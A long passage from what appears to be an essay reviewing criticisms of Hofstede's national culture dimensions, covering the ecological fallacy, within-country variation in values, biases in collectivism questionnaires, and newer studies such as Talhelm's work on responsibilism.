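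Much of this dispute is about what "culture" means. In the BBVA OpenMind essay, Hofstede defined it as "the collective programming of the mind" that distinguishes one group or category of people from another. A nation is such a category if its members differ on average from other people, so by that definition he did study culture. Baskerville wanted the word to mean something richer. If she is right, no country score can measure a culture, however good the sample, but it can still describe how average answers differ between countries. Anthropologists' practice doesn't settle the matter, since they want to know different things. Hofstede could quote one in his support, Malcolm Chapman, who admired his work but also remarked that people who take the scores as given seldom ask how Hofstede arrived at them.

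Baskerville's suspicion that the scores track social and economic conditions is more serious, because it would matter whatever the scores were called. It is hard to dismiss for individualism, which correlates closely with national wealth. It is less convincing for power distance, since a difference in wealth can hardly explain why France scored 68 and Germany 35.

### Culture as meaning

The French researcher Philippe d'Iribarne accepts that nations have cultures but doubts that a position on a scale captures them. For *La Logique de l'honneur* (1989), he studied three aluminium plants owned by the same French company, one each in France, the United States and the Netherlands. Like Hofstede, he compared similar workplaces, but he listened to how people explained their conduct instead of averaging their answers. His *National Cultures and Organisations in Search of a Theory* (2009) contrasts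 the American idea of a contract with the French idea of a *métier*, a trade or profession with its own duties and standing.

Suppose a supervisor checks a technician's work every evening. An American technician may accept this if the checks follow the terms they agreed. A French technician may take it as an insult to her professional judgement, though she would accept an order from the same supervisor without complaint. Hofstede's power distance scores, 40 for the United States and 68 for France, suggest that the French tolerate more inequality. A reader could not tell from those scores that the French technician would be the one to object.

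In d'Iribarne's view, an account of culture as shared meaning suits a close-knit community better than a nation full of conflict. *Theorising National Cultures* (d'Iribarne, 2014) proposes instead that the people of a country share a central fear and ideas about how to escape it. A union leader and a factory owner can have this fear in common even if they disagree about almost everything else.

Hofstede called the two approaches complementary in 1999, saying that he had supplied a skeleton and d'Iribarne the flesh. The approaches fit together in this way if people in different countries understand the survey questions alike. *The French culturalist way* (2012), a review of a later book by d'Iribarne, describes how much the meaning of a company's stated values can vary between cultures. If the same is true of "afraid" or "respect" in a questionnaire, the flaw is in Hofstede's survey data,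 and adding respondents will not fix it. The survey's correlations with outside evidence make it unlikely that the questions meant entirely different things in different countries, but they cannot show what a French or an American employee had in mind when she answered.

Another researcher could visit the same three plants as d'Iribarne and identify a different central fear. His theory is also hard to disprove, because it allows the same fear to lead people to opposite behaviour, whereas Hofstede's prediction about strikes was specific enough to be proved wrong.

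## Why a country's score does not describe a person

Even if Hofstede's critics are wrong and every one of his scores accurately describes its country, a manager could learn little about a new colleague from Guatemala from that country's individualism score of 6. Survey answers that correlate across countries may not correlate across individuals, so the colleague may not have an "individualism" of the kind the score measures. Even when a value does apply to individuals, people in the same country usually differ from one another much more than country averages do.

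### Robinson's census figures

In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), the sociologist Robinson demonstrated the first problem using figures from the 1930 US census. Among people aged ten and over, about 10 percent of those born abroad were illiterate, compared with 3 percent of those born in the United States. Being foreign-born therefore had a weak positive correlation with being illiterate (0.118). But when Robinson compared the percentages of foreign-born and illiterate people in each of the 48 states, the correlation was −0.526, so states with a higher percentage of immigrants tended to have a lower percentage of illiterate people. Someone who had only the state figures might have concluded that immigrants were more literate than people born in the United States. The likely explanation is that immigrants mostly settled in states where the native-born had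 been to good schools.

A correlation across groups can be much stronger than the correlation among individuals, even when both point the same way. Being black and being illiterate correlated at 0.203 among individuals, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across nine large divisions of the country. Similarly, Hofstede found a correlation of 0.84 between individualism and national wealth, but the correlation among people within a country could be much weaker.

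Group percentages don't show whether the people with one trait are the same people who have another. Robinson's figures for New England cover 6.7 million people, of whom 76,000 were black and 244,000 were illiterate. Those totals would be the same whether none of the black residents were illiterate or all of them were. About 4,000 of them were, which could only be found by counting individuals.

Social scientists now use the term *ecological fallacy* for inferring something about individuals from a relation that holds only between group averages. Robinson thought that researchers used group figures only because they had no individual ones, and he went too far in calling the resulting correlations meaningless. The state figures were correct about states, and a government deciding where to build schools would have wanted them. Hofstede also wanted to compare countries, so Robinson's argument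 is not an objection to Hofstede's country scores, only to using them to draw conclusions about individuals.

### An example with three countries

In a hypothetical survey, three employees in each of three countries rate, from 1 to 7, how afraid they are to disagree with their boss ("fear") and how much they want a boss who decides alone ("wish").

| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
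| First employee | fear 1, wish 5 | fear 2, wish 6 | fear 3, wish 7 |
| Second employee | fear 3, wish 3 | fear 4, wish 4 | fear 5, wish 5 |
| Third employee | fear 5, wish 1 | fear 6, wish 2 | fear 7, wish 3 |
| Average | fear 3, wish 3 | fear 4, wish 4 | fear 5, wish 5 |

Average fear and the average preference for a boss who decides alone rise together from country A to country C, with a correlation of +1. Within each country the correlation is −1, because the more frightened employees are, the less they want the boss to decide alone. Both patterns could easily occur in real data. Companies in C may be more hierarchical, which makes their staff both more fearful and more used to taking orders, while in every country the employees who most want a say may be those who have clashed with their boss and become fearful as a result.

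Across all nine employees, the correlation is −0.6. It follows from an equation in Robinson's paper, rearranged here:

$$r = \eta_x\eta_y\,r_b + \sqrt{1-\eta_x^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_y^2}\;r_w$$

Here *r* is the correlation among all the individuals, $r_b$ is the correlation between group averages and $r_w$ is the average correlation within groups. For each answer, $\eta^2$ is the share of its variation that lies between groups. In the example this share is 0.2 for both answers, so *r* = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6. The country-level correlation is perfect, but its weight is only 0.2 because most of the variation is between people in the same country.

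Adding the two answers together gives a simple power distance score. The country averages are 6, 8 and 10, which puts the countries in a sensible order, so the score works for comparing countries. But it can't tell colleagues apart, because every employee in A scores exactly 6, including the one who is unafraid and likes taking orders and the one who is frightened and wants a say.

### Cultures are not "king-size individuals"

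Hofstede insisted that "cultures are not king-size individuals", in a 2001 passage that Komisarof and Akaliyski quote. He thought that ideas developed to explain one person's personality could not explain how a culture works. Komisarof and Akaliyski add that a culture arises from the way people interact, so it can have properties that none of its members has. For example, a hung jury is indecisive as a group because its members have each decided firmly and disagree.

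Hofstede's questions therefore need not form a scale for individuals. If a researcher gives them to 500 people in one country and gets a poor Cronbach's alpha, this shows that those people's answers to different questions are not closely correlated, but Hofstede never said they would be. Fischer, Vauclair and colleagues note in *Are individual-level and country-level value structures different?* that Hofstede did not find matching dimensions at the individual level. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who developed another widely used survey of values, also found different sets of values for individuals and for countries.

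The argument is sound, but it means that Hofstede's questionnaire cannot measure how individualist a particular employee is. A researcher who wants to know that needs a scale designed for individuals. The argument also does not account for the poor alphas that Gerlach and Eriksson found for VSM 2013, because they calculated them across countries, where Hofstede did expect the answers to correlate.

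### How researchers and trainers apply the scores to individuals

Hofstede's warning has had limited effect. In *On the misuse of national culture dimensions* (2012), Brewer and Venaik complained that researchers and teachers kept applying his scores, and those of GLOBE, to individuals. In *The Ecological Fallacy in National Culture Research* (2014), they examined five articles from leading journals and argued that culture researchers had often overlooked the fallacy despite the warnings. They wrote in *Critical issues in the Hofstede and GLOBE national culture models* (2013) that nobody should use the scores to infer what a manager or an organisation will do or prefer.

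Five articles cannot show how common the practice is, but other examples are easy to find. In *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) quote one study that measured managers' cultural background by their passports and another that sorted participants into high and low power distance groups by country of origin. They also criticize the habit of using country scores and adding a paragraph about the limitations, because "acknowledging limitations does not resolve them."

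Such studies have no data on the participants' own values. If the two groups behave differently, the researcher attributes the difference to power distance, though it could come from anything else that differs between the countries. This gives every member of a group the group's average, a simpler error than the one Robinson described, which concerns relations between two variables. A country's average height is a reasonable first guess at the height of a stranger from there, because each person has a height. Hofstede's scores are less suited to this use because the answers behind them may not measure any single quality in a person.

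Training courses can make the same mistake. According to the World Economic Forum's *Do you culturally stereotype your colleagues?* (2016), Taras thinks companies have taught employees useless or even harmful ways of dealing with foreign colleagues. For example, an American lawyer may learn to treat a Chinese lawyer as less individualist, though the two are probably much alike in this respect because they have similar social and economic positions.

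Hofstede is partly to blame for the practice of applying country scores to individuals. Gerhart notes in *How Much Does National Culture Constrain Organizational Culture?* (2008) that in 1980 Hofstede described values as "an attribute of individuals as well as of collectivities". Hofstede also advised managers on protecting an employee's face, which meant treating one person according to where that person comes from. McSweeney took up Brewer and Venaik's case in *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013), but objected most to a stronger form of the error, in which national culture determines what people do and leaves no room for other influences or their own choices.

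### How much values vary within countries

If nearly everyone in a country held the same values, using the country's average to describe each person would do little harm. Researchers can check this by dividing the variation in people's answers into a part between countries and a part within them. The part between countries would be 100 percent of the total if all compatriots gave the same answers, and zero if every country had the same average.

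Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three large data sets to examine how much people's values differ between countries. The first covered 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, who filled in Schwartz's values survey. The second used a different questionnaire, given to representative samples totalling 42,359 people in 19 European countries. The third was the World Values Survey, with 84,887 people in 62 countries. On average, country accounted for only 2–12 percent of the variation between individuals, according to Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*. People everywhere tended to rate values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence as important. Fischer and Schwartz concluded that culture does not determine values, except perhaps conformity, the only kind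 of value that seemed likely to be shared within a culture. Conformity is close to what many people mean by collectivism.

The results for Hofstede's own questions are similar. Taras and colleagues report that country accounted for 4.2 percent of the variation in the IBM answers by Hofstede's own calculation, and for 1–7 percent in a later re-analysis by Barry Gerhart and Meiyu Fang. *Personality traits across countries* gives an average of 1.8 percent for personality. Nationality therefore seems to be a weak predictor of a person's values and an even weaker predictor of their personality.

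Even these small percentages are upper limits for the influence of culture, since countries also differ in their laws, wages and schools. Gerhart separated culture from these other differences in GLOBE's data on how organisations work. Country accounted for 23 percent of the variation between organisations, but GLOBE's measures of national culture accounted for 6 percent.

Taras and colleagues found a larger figure by pooling 558 studies that had used Hofstede's questionnaire or similar ones, covering 32 countries and regions. Between 16 and 21 percent of the variation in the four original dimensions lay between countries, and the rest within them. Each data point was the average for a sample, such as a class of students or a group of managers, though people often quote the result as if it were about individuals: "80 percent of the variation in values is within countries". Averaging had already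 removed most of the differences between individuals. Country's share of the variation between individuals would therefore be smaller than 16–21 percent, as it is in the other studies.

### Whether class and occupation matter more

Taras and colleagues also argued that there are better ways to group people than by country. They suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may have work values closer to those of a lawyer in Shanghai than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away. In their data, occupation accounted for nearly half of the variation in power distance, far more than country did. This makes sense because power distance is measured largely by questions about bosses, which managers and their subordinates are likely to answer differently.

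Their case is weaker elsewhere. For masculinity, country accounted for 18.5 percent of the variation and occupation for 12.8 percent. They still preferred occupation because it had a higher F-statistic, which takes into account that there were only seven occupational groups. But F does not measure how much groups differ, and Gerhart criticises earlier research, including Hofstede's, for using it that way. Many of the other groupings they favoured, such as economic freedom, corruption and income inequality, are themselves national statistics, so differences between those groups are little evidence that countries don't matter.

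Taras told the World Economic Forum that he could predict people's cultural values fairly accurately from their income but would probably get them wrong from their nationality. *A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) found the opposite pattern in individuals' answers. It compared groups on 22 measures of values and attitudes, using World Values Survey answers from 86,272 people in 60 countries. The overlap between two groups, meaning the percentage of their distributions of answers that coincides, averaged 84 percent for pairs of countries and 96 percent for pairs of income groups or education levels. Countries were also less alike than religious denominations, age groups or the two sexes. These results suggest that income and nationality would both usually be poor guides to a person's values, but that nationality would be the better of the two. The paper did not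 compare occupations, though, so two lawyers from different countries may still have more in common than their nationalities suggest.

### The chance that two people reverse the country ranking

A percentage of variation is easier to picture as the chance that a random person from the lower-scoring of two countries outscores a random person from the higher-scoring one. This example uses 12 percent, the top of the range from Fischer and Schwartz's analysis, because it gives nationality the most weight. People's scores in each country are assumed to follow a normal distribution, with the same spread everywhere. One country's average is a standard deviation above the average of all countries, and the other's is a standard deviation below it.

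If the total variance is 1, the standard deviation of the country averages is √0.12 = 0.346, so the two countries are 0.693 apart. The standard deviation among people within a country is √0.88 = 0.938. For two people picked independently, one from each country, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.938 = 1.327. The person from the lower-scoring country comes out ahead with probability

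$$P = \Phi\left(-\frac{0.693}{1.327}\right) = \Phi(-0.52) \approx 0.30$$

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard normal distribution below a certain value. Anyone who used the country averages to guess which of the two people scored higher would be wrong 30 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for tossing a coin. If country accounted for only 2 percent of the variation, the guess would be wrong 42 percent of the time. Even for two countries near opposite ends of the ranking, each two standard deviations from the average, it would be wrong 15 percent of the time in the 12 percent case.

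These figures probably exaggerate how often people's real values reverse the ranking. Careless answers and misread questions add to the variation within a country. If they accounted for half of it, the first figure would drop from 30 to 23 percent. On a real five-point question, many pairs of people would also give the same answer.

The size of the difference also depends heavily on the question. Hanel and colleagues found an average difference between countries of 0.39 standard deviations, which corresponds to a 39 percent chance of a reversal under the same assumptions. But on sexual morality, which included abortion and homosexuality, the overlap between Pakistan and the most permissive countries, the Netherlands and Sweden, was only 6 percent, so a guess based on nationality would rarely be wrong.

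### The case for comparing nations

Defenders of national comparisons can accept that people within a country differ. People in one country generally live under the same laws, go through the same school system and follow much of the same media, so it is reasonable to expect their average scores to differ from those of neighbouring countries. Hofstede also reported in *What did GLOBE really measure?* (2006) that the Danish and Dutch organisational units he studied in the 1980s differed less on the IBM questions than countries did.

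Minkov and Hofstede ran a more direct test in 2012. If national borders did not mark differences in values, a region near a border should often resemble the region across it more than distant parts of its own country. They used a statistical procedure to group 299 regions in 28 countries by the similarity of their average answers to the World Values Survey. Most regions were grouped with others from the same country. In a 2021 paper on "nationology", Plamen Akaliyski, Christian Welzel, Michael Harris Bond and Minkov compared a national culture to a gravitational field, which holds individuals and subcultures in orbit around a centre without putting them all in one place. They found that country accounted for most of the variation in values once they averaged the answers by town or region.

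This is good evidence that national averages describe something real, though perhaps not only culture. Regions of one country usually share a government, a survey company and a translation of the questionnaire, and an oddly translated question would also make their answers look alike.

The clustering of regions is compatible with the large differences between individuals, because averaging cancels those differences out. Let ρ be the share of the variation between individuals that lies between countries, and *n* the number of people surveyed in each country. The reliability of the country averages, meaning the share of the variation between them that reflects real differences rather than the luck of who happened to be surveyed, is

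$$R = \frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

When ρ is 0.12, a country average based on one person has a reliability of 0.12, compared with 0.87 for 50 people and 0.99 for 1,000. When ρ is 0.02, an average based on 1,000 people still has a reliability of 0.95. In the example above, the two countries' averages differ by 0.69, and with 1,000 respondents in each country the standard error of that difference would be about 0.04. A new survey of that size would almost certainly put the countries in the same order, even though the order would be reversed in 30 percent of random pairs of people, one from each country.

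A small difference is therefore more useful for decisions about many people than for decisions about one. Gerhart notes that the 6 percent he attributed to national culture corresponds to a correlation of 0.24, about the same as for some tests employers use to select staff. Such a test is often wrong about a single applicant but is still useful to a company that hires thousands. Similarly, a country's average can help a company plan a product for a million customers there, but it is weak evidence about one customer who asks a person or a chatbot for advice.

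## Questionnaires comparing East Asians and North Americans

In the 1990s, psychologists wrote many questionnaires to measure how individualist or collectivist a person is, and expected East Asians to score as more collectivist than North Americans. The answers mostly did not show this, and psychologists still disagree about whether the questionnaires or the expectation was wrong.

### Independent and interdependent selves

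The theory behind many of these questionnaires dates from 1991, when the psychologists Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama argued that culture shapes how people see themselves, which psychologists call their self-construal. In the theory, as Vignoles, Owe and colleagues (2016) summarise it in *Beyond the ‘East–West’ Dichotomy*, Western cultures promote an independent self, which is stable and separate from its surroundings. Most other cultures promote an interdependent self, which is closely tied to other people and changes with the situation. People with an independent self try to be unique and act on their own thoughts and goals, while people with an interdependent self try to fit in and do what the situation requires.

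The concept of self-construal moved the contrast from countries to individuals, because a self-construal belongs to one person and a psychologist can ask about it directly. Theodore Singelis published the best-known scale in 1994, with 12 statements about independence and 12 about interdependence. People rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One independence statement is "Being able to take care of myself is a primary concern for me", and one interdependence statement is about keeping one's opinions to oneself to avoid an argument with the group. The two sets of statements are scored separately, so a person can score high on both.

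### Triandis's horizontal and vertical forms

The psychologist Harry Triandis thought "individualist" and "collectivist" were too broad to measure well, because each covered both people who value equality and people who accept differences in rank. He called the egalitarian forms horizontal and the hierarchical forms vertical. *Horizontal and Vertical Dimensions of Individualism and Collectivism* (Singelis, Triandis and colleagues, 1995) measured each of the four resulting types with eight statements. The example cultures below were Triandis's suggestions, not results.

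| Form | How people see themselves | Example cultures | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal individualism | Separate from others and equal to them | Sweden, Australia | "One should live one's life independently of others." |
| Vertical individualism | Separate from others and competing with them | United States, France | "Winning is everything." |
| Horizontal collectivism | Part of a group of equals | Israeli kibbutzim, many monastic orders | "I feel good when I cooperate with others." |
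| Vertical collectivism | Part of a group with ranks, for which they make sacrifices | India, traditional Greece | "I would do what would please my family, even if I detested that activity." |

The vertical forms add something like power distance to a measure of individuals, but they match Hofstede's dimension only loosely. France is individualist and has a high power distance, but the United States scores only 40 on power distance, so Triandis's American competitor does not necessarily defer to a boss.

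Singelis and colleagues tried the four scales on 267 students in Illinois and Hawaii. Cronbach's alpha was between 0.67 and 0.74 for each scale, close to the conventional minimum of 0.70. The students also estimated how likely they were to give in to pressure to do something distasteful. Vertical individualists gave higher estimates and horizontal individualists lower ones, a difference that a single individualism score would have hidden.

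### What the questionnaires found

Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier, in *Rethinking Individualism and Collectivism* (2002), combined the results of 83 studies. European Americans generally valued personal independence more than other people did and felt less duty towards their in-groups. But the results for three East Asian countries were very different:

- Chinese participants were much less individualist than European Americans and much more collectivist.
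- Japanese participants were no more collectivist than European Americans.
- Korean participants were no more collectivist either, even though South Korea's original individualism score of 18 is slightly below China's and 73 points below that of the United States.

Most of the studies compared one group of students from each of two countries. Oyserman and colleagues considered this a central weakness, because two groups of students cannot represent two societies. The studies also defined and measured collectivism in very different ways, so some of the contrast between China and Korea may come from the choice of questionnaire.

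Some Japanese psychologists thought the results for Japan were correct. Yohtaro Takano and Eiko Osaka argued in a 1999 review that research comparing Japanese with Americans did not support the common view that the Japanese are more collectivist. Vivian Vignoles says in the University of Sussex's *New Global Study debunks East vs West Cultural Stereotypes* that Japanese psychologists have traced this view to the Second World War. New country scores put Japan level with the United States, which is consistent with Takano and Osaka's conclusion.

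A later analysis in *Cross-Cultural Research* (2025) combined 76 studies in which East Asians and North Americans had filled in questionnaires on individualism or collectivism. It found no reliable difference in collectivism between the two groups. Dolan (2026), in *Massive study upends our understanding of the psychology of collectivism*, writes that the questionnaires did no better than a coin flip at detecting the expected differences. If there were a difference, even a slightly insensitive questionnaire would get its direction right more often than not, so either the difference is absent or something is cancelling it out.

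Answers to single statements can even reverse the expected pattern. The psychologist Thomas Talhelm and colleagues asked cultural psychologists to predict whether Americans or Chinese would agree more with certain statements, and compared the predictions with real answers on a seven-point scale. Rutar (2026), in *Westerners are warm fuzzy collectivists, not competitive egoists*, gives two examples from their paper:

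| Statement | Where most experts expected more agreement | Average in China | Average in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Winning is everything" | United States | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| "My relationships with others are more important than my own accomplishments" | China | 3.7 | 4.6 |

The experts were wrong about both. Chinese respondents rejected winning, with an average below the midpoint of 4, but less firmly than the Americans did.

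Cultural psychologists had known for years that there was a problem with collectivism scales. In *How a misunderstanding knocked 30 years of collectivism research off course*, a 2026 article on Springer Nature's Research Communities website, Talhelm recalls that when he was a research assistant at the University of Michigan about 20 years ago, leading researchers told him not to use the scales because they "don't work", meaning that the results looked strange. If researchers trust a scale only when it gives the expected result, no scale can show that the expectation is wrong. Vignoles and colleagues make this criticism of research on self-construals, where psychologists often blamed unwelcome results on their samples or measures. An explanation of the strange results therefore needs support beyond the fact that it preserves the contrast between East and West.

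### Agreeing with everything

People in some countries tend to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of their content. Psychologists call this acquiescence. It is one of several response styles, which are habits of using a rating scale that have little to do with the question. Someone with this habit may agree that they often do their own thing, which is supposed to measure individualism, and also that they enjoy other people's company, which is supposed to measure collectivism.

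If everyone in a country rates every statement one point too high, the country will look both more independent and more interdependent than it is. Researchers can prevent this by including statements that an interdependent person would reject, so that the bias raises the score on some statements and lowers it on others. Vignoles and colleagues point out that the usual self-construal scales contain few or no such statements. They suspect that independence and interdependence look unrelated on these scales partly because of acquiescence, which makes people who agree with one set of statements more likely to agree with the other.

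Owe, Vignoles and colleagues (2011), in *Contextualism as an Important Facet of Individualism-Collectivism*, dealt with the problem after collecting the data. They had 3,552 people in 16 countries answer 23 self-construal statements, then adjusted each person's answers for their overall tendency to agree. Independence and interdependence had poor reliability as separate scales, but a single scale running from one to the other had an alpha of 0.63 across individuals and 0.81 across countries. The correction is rough because 14 of the statements were about independence and nine about interdependence. A truly independent person would therefore also tend to have a high average, and the adjustment would remove some of that independence along with the bias.

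Acquiescence can hide real differences, but it cannot explain the two answers from China and the United States. If the Chinese had simply agreed more with everything, they would have scored higher on both statements, yet they scored 1.2 points higher on winning and 0.9 points lower on relationships. Comparing the two statements within each country removes any bias that affects both equally:

$$(3.5 - 3.7) - (2.3 - 4.6) = -0.2 + 2.3 = 2.1$$

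Relative to how they rated relationships, the Chinese rated winning 2.1 points higher than the Americans did. Correcting for acquiescence does not change this gap.

### Comparing oneself with one's neighbours

A second possibility is that people judge themselves against those around them. A Japanese woman who gives up most weekends to her parents may think of herself as rather independent if her sisters give up every weekend. An American who phones his mother twice a week may think of himself as devoted. Steven Heine, Darrin Lehman and colleagues named this the reference-group effect in 2002.

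A simple model shows what the effect can do. Let *t* be how collectivist a person really is, relative to a world average of zero, and let μ be the average in that person's country. On a seven-point scale, the person answers

$$x = 4 + t - \lambda\mu$$

where λ is how far people correct for what is normal in their country. The country's average answer is then 4 + (1 − λ)μ. If λ is 0, the averages show the full difference between countries. If λ is 1, every country averages 4 and the difference disappears, although the scale still ranks compatriots correctly. This would explain how a scale can seem reliable within each country and yet fail to distinguish between countries. But a reversal requires λ to be greater than 1, meaning that people overcorrect for their surroundings. The effect is therefore a good explanation for finding no difference and a poor one for Americans agreeing more that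 relationships come before accomplishments.

Heine and colleagues tested the effect in two ways. When they told participants which nationality to compare themselves with, the expected differences between Japanese and North Americans grew. This is suggestive, but a participant who compares herself with "most Americans" has to rely on her beliefs about Americans, which may be the stereotype in dispute. The researchers also found that people from different cultural backgrounds who lived in the same country differed more than people from different countries did. This is stronger evidence, because people in the same country are more likely to compare themselves with the same people.

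Singelis and colleagues compared about 100 students of Asian descent with about 100 of European descent, all at American universities. The Asian group scored higher on vertical collectivism, as the reference-group effect would predict for groups living in the same country. But they reported a difference on only this one of the four scales. If the only problem were that people in different countries compare themselves with different neighbours, the two groups should have differed on horizontal collectivism as well. The horizontal statements concern cooperation and enjoying other people's company, while the vertical ones concern family duty and sacrifice, so the content of the questions seems to matter too.

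The same statement can also bring different comparisons to mind. Talhelm's earlier essay for the Association for Psychological Science, *Why Your Understanding of Collectivism Is Probably Wrong*, gives the example of "doing my own thing". A high-school student in Shanghai might take the phrase to mean wearing red shoes, while a New Yorker might take it to mean living alone for 30 years. Some researchers therefore recommended asking about concrete situations.

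### Warmth and duty

Talhelm accepts that there is evidence for both of these biases, but thinks the more basic problem was that psychologists had misunderstood collectivism. Many of their statements, such as "I like sharing little things with my neighbors", describe friendliness rather than obligations to other people. An American engineer might enjoy cooperating with her colleagues, like her neighbours and love her grandmother, but never consider turning down a job in another city to look after her. She would agree with many of these statements, but Hofstede would have called her an individualist.

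The psychologists Brewer and Chen (2007) had already observed, in *Where (Who) Are Collectives in Collectivism?*, that questionnaires on collectivism rarely mentioned collectives and asked mainly about networks of personal relationships. Talhelm's complaint is related but different, because he wants more attention to close relationships, as long as the questions are about duties.

The way psychologists choose questions probably contributed to the mistake. They usually keep the statements that correlate best with one another, often among students in one country. Singelis and colleagues described the drawback of this method using a few statements about family, including "We should keep our aging parents with us at home". These distinguished cultures very well but had an alpha of only 0.38 in earlier research, because most Americans disagreed with them. A statement that nearly everyone in a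 country rejects cannot correlate strongly with anything there. Sociability varies a great deal among students on any campus, so selecting for consistency within one country favours questions about friendliness over those that best reveal differences between countries.

Talhelm also had evidence that close ties do not always feel warm. In a 2019 study with Shi Liu and colleagues, Chinese and American participants read about situations such as an eager coworker offering to look over an important project, and wrote what might happen next. Some imagined the coworker secretly throwing away pages. Such suspicion appeared in 38 percent of Chinese responses and 16 percent of American ones, although the Chinese participants were more likely to describe coworkers as a family. Talhelm argues that tight ties create this tension because people who depend on one another have more to lose from a rival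 in the group. Corruption and the memory of the Cultural Revolution, when neighbours denounced one another, could also explain suspicion in China. He therefore compared regions within China and found more suspicion in those that traditionally grew rice, which required farmers to share water and labour.

### Responsibilism in 100 cultures

In September 2026, Talhelm and colleagues published a test of this idea in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They divided what earlier questionnaires had called collectivism into two parts. "Warm fuzzy" collectivism means feeling and expressing warmth towards everyone, whether close or distant, and disliking competition and self-interest. Responsibilism means having binding duties to particular people, such as parents, relatives and close friends, without necessarily feeling warmly towards them. It involves no duty to strangers.

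The paper's terms are not neutral. Downes (2026), in *Defining collectivism as duties in relationships rather than generalized warmth*, thought the paper might have found a real mistake but complained of its "loaded terminology". The label "warm fuzzy" makes one kind of concern for others sound less serious than the other. It doesn't affect the survey results, but it could bias a reader towards accepting that only duties count as collectivism.

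According to the ResponseSource press release *New study challenges traditional cultural ideas about collectivism*, a study surveyed 12,247 people in 100 countries that together contain about 90 percent of the world's population. It used a new scale with questions about concrete duties, such as whether families should care for ageing parents at home. Africa and South Asia scored highest on collectivism, followed by East, Southeast and Central Asia, while North America, Europe and Australia scored lowest. East Asia was therefore more collectivist than the West on this scale, but not at the extreme where much of psychology had placed it. Answers to the new scale had little in common with answers to eight of the most-cited collectivism scales.

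Finding the expected contrast is weak evidence on its own, because Talhelm already knew from earlier research that statements about duties tended to produce it. The comparisons with facts from outside the questionnaire are more informative. Responsibilism predicted these better than the older scales did:

- how many people live alone;
- whether people give blood for relatives or for strangers;
- whether people think someone should lie in court to protect a friend.

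The first of these nearly measures the same thing twice, since fewer people will live alone in a country where people think parents should live with their children. Blood donation is a better test because the questions about ageing parents don't mention it. Even so, hospitals in many poorer countries ask patients' families to replace the blood they use, so the figures partly reflect how the blood service works. The result about courts shows duty to a friend overriding duty to everyone else. Rutar adds that people in countries with high responsibilism are less likely to return a stranger's lost wallet. A scale that counted kindness to everyone as collectivism could not have explained this pattern.

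Wealth may still explain part of the result, as it may for Hofstede's scores. Where the state pays no pension and nursing homes are scarce, adult children have to look after their parents whatever they believe about duty, and they may come to think it is right because they can't avoid it. Africa and South Asia, the two regions with the highest responsibilism, are also poor. Comparing people in different countries who have the same income and access to care would help show whether national differences remain.

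A reader who commented on Talhelm's earlier essay asked whether collectivism should be kept apart from familism, meaning attachment and duty to one's family. Researchers had already used the statement about ageing parents to measure familism among Hispanic people. If responsibilism is mostly familism, it may not predict how someone behaves towards an employer or a village. But Hofstede's main example of an in-group was the extended family, so by his definition a question about caring for parents measures collectivism much better than his own questions about training and ventilation.

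The comparisons with living arrangements and blood donation are also between countries, so they do not show that, within one country, the people who score highest on responsibilism are the ones who give blood only to relatives. Psychologists wrote these scales to describe individuals, so the scales need that evidence too. The averages are reasonably precise, with about 120 participants per country, but only if those participants resemble their compatriots.

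### Seven ways to be independent or interdependent

Talhelm and colleagues recovered a difference between East and West by dividing collectivism in two. The contrast was much less clear-cut when Vignoles and colleagues divided self-construal into seven parts. Vignoles and colleagues used answers from 2,924 students in 16 countries to work out which ways of being independent or interdependent go together. They then tested the result on 7,279 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 countries, including many in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East, which comparisons between Americans and East Asians leave out.

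| Area of life | More independent | More interdependent |
|---|---|---|
| Defining oneself | Being different from others | Being similar to others |
| Experiencing oneself | Feeling self-contained | Feeling connected to others |
| Making decisions | Directing oneself | Being open to others' influence |
| Looking after oneself | Relying on oneself | Depending on others |
| Moving between situations | Staying the same | Changing with the situation |
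| Communicating | Expressing oneself | Preserving harmony |
| Conflicting interests | Putting oneself first | Putting commitment to others first |

Markus and Kitayama had described most of these qualities in 1991, and researchers widely assumed that they occurred together. On that assumption, the engineer who lets her parents influence her decision should also avoid arguments and put her family's interests before her own. But she could argue loudly with her parents, make up her own mind, and then turn down the job because her grandmother needs her. She would be independent in how she decides and communicates, but interdependent when interests conflict. An average across all seven areas would put her somewhere in the middle and not show these differences.

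Vignoles and colleagues found that cultural groups, too, combined particular kinds of independence with particular kinds of interdependence. The combinations varied with a society's wealth and religious heritage as well as its individualism. The results gave some support to Markus and Kitayama's description of North Americans and East Asians, but a single scale from independent to interdependent could not describe the differences around the world. In more recent research, people from Mediterranean societies described themselves as more self-reliant and expressive than both East Asians and people in Britain and the United States, but also as more committed to those close to them.

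Markus and Kitayama have since revised their view. With other researchers, they now treat independence and interdependence as properties of cultures, which reward certain ways of thinking and behaving. People in the same culture can respond to these rewards differently, so there is no reason to expect one person to have all the interdependent qualities. This brings the theory back towards Hofstede's position that a culture is not a large individual, and it weakens the case for giving someone a single interdependence score. Vignoles and colleagues went further and questioned whether the qualities form a single dimension even in comparisons between cultures.

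## Later national surveys and the revised individualism scores

Researchers who compare whole countries have mostly kept the idea of a single dimension but replaced Hofstede's questions and samples. Their country scores agree more closely with one another than with his. The newer scores also put Japan roughly level with the United States, and scholars disagree about whether this corrects an old stereotype or results from asking the wrong questions.

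### Schwartz, GLOBE and the Inglehart–Welzel map

Schwartz asked people to rate values such as obedience, curiosity and social order by how much each one guides their lives. When he compared country averages, he found a dimension close to Hofstede's individualism and called it autonomy versus embeddedness. In autonomous cultures, people value their own ideas and pleasures and encourage one another to express them. In embedded cultures, people find meaning mainly through their group and value tradition, security and obedience. Most of Schwartz's respondents were teachers and students. *A 21st Century Assessment of Values across the Global Workforce* adds scores from managers and professionals in 50 societies, who are more like the IBM staff Hofstede surveyed. Komisarof and Akaliyski report that Japan scores slightly higher on autonomy than the United States.

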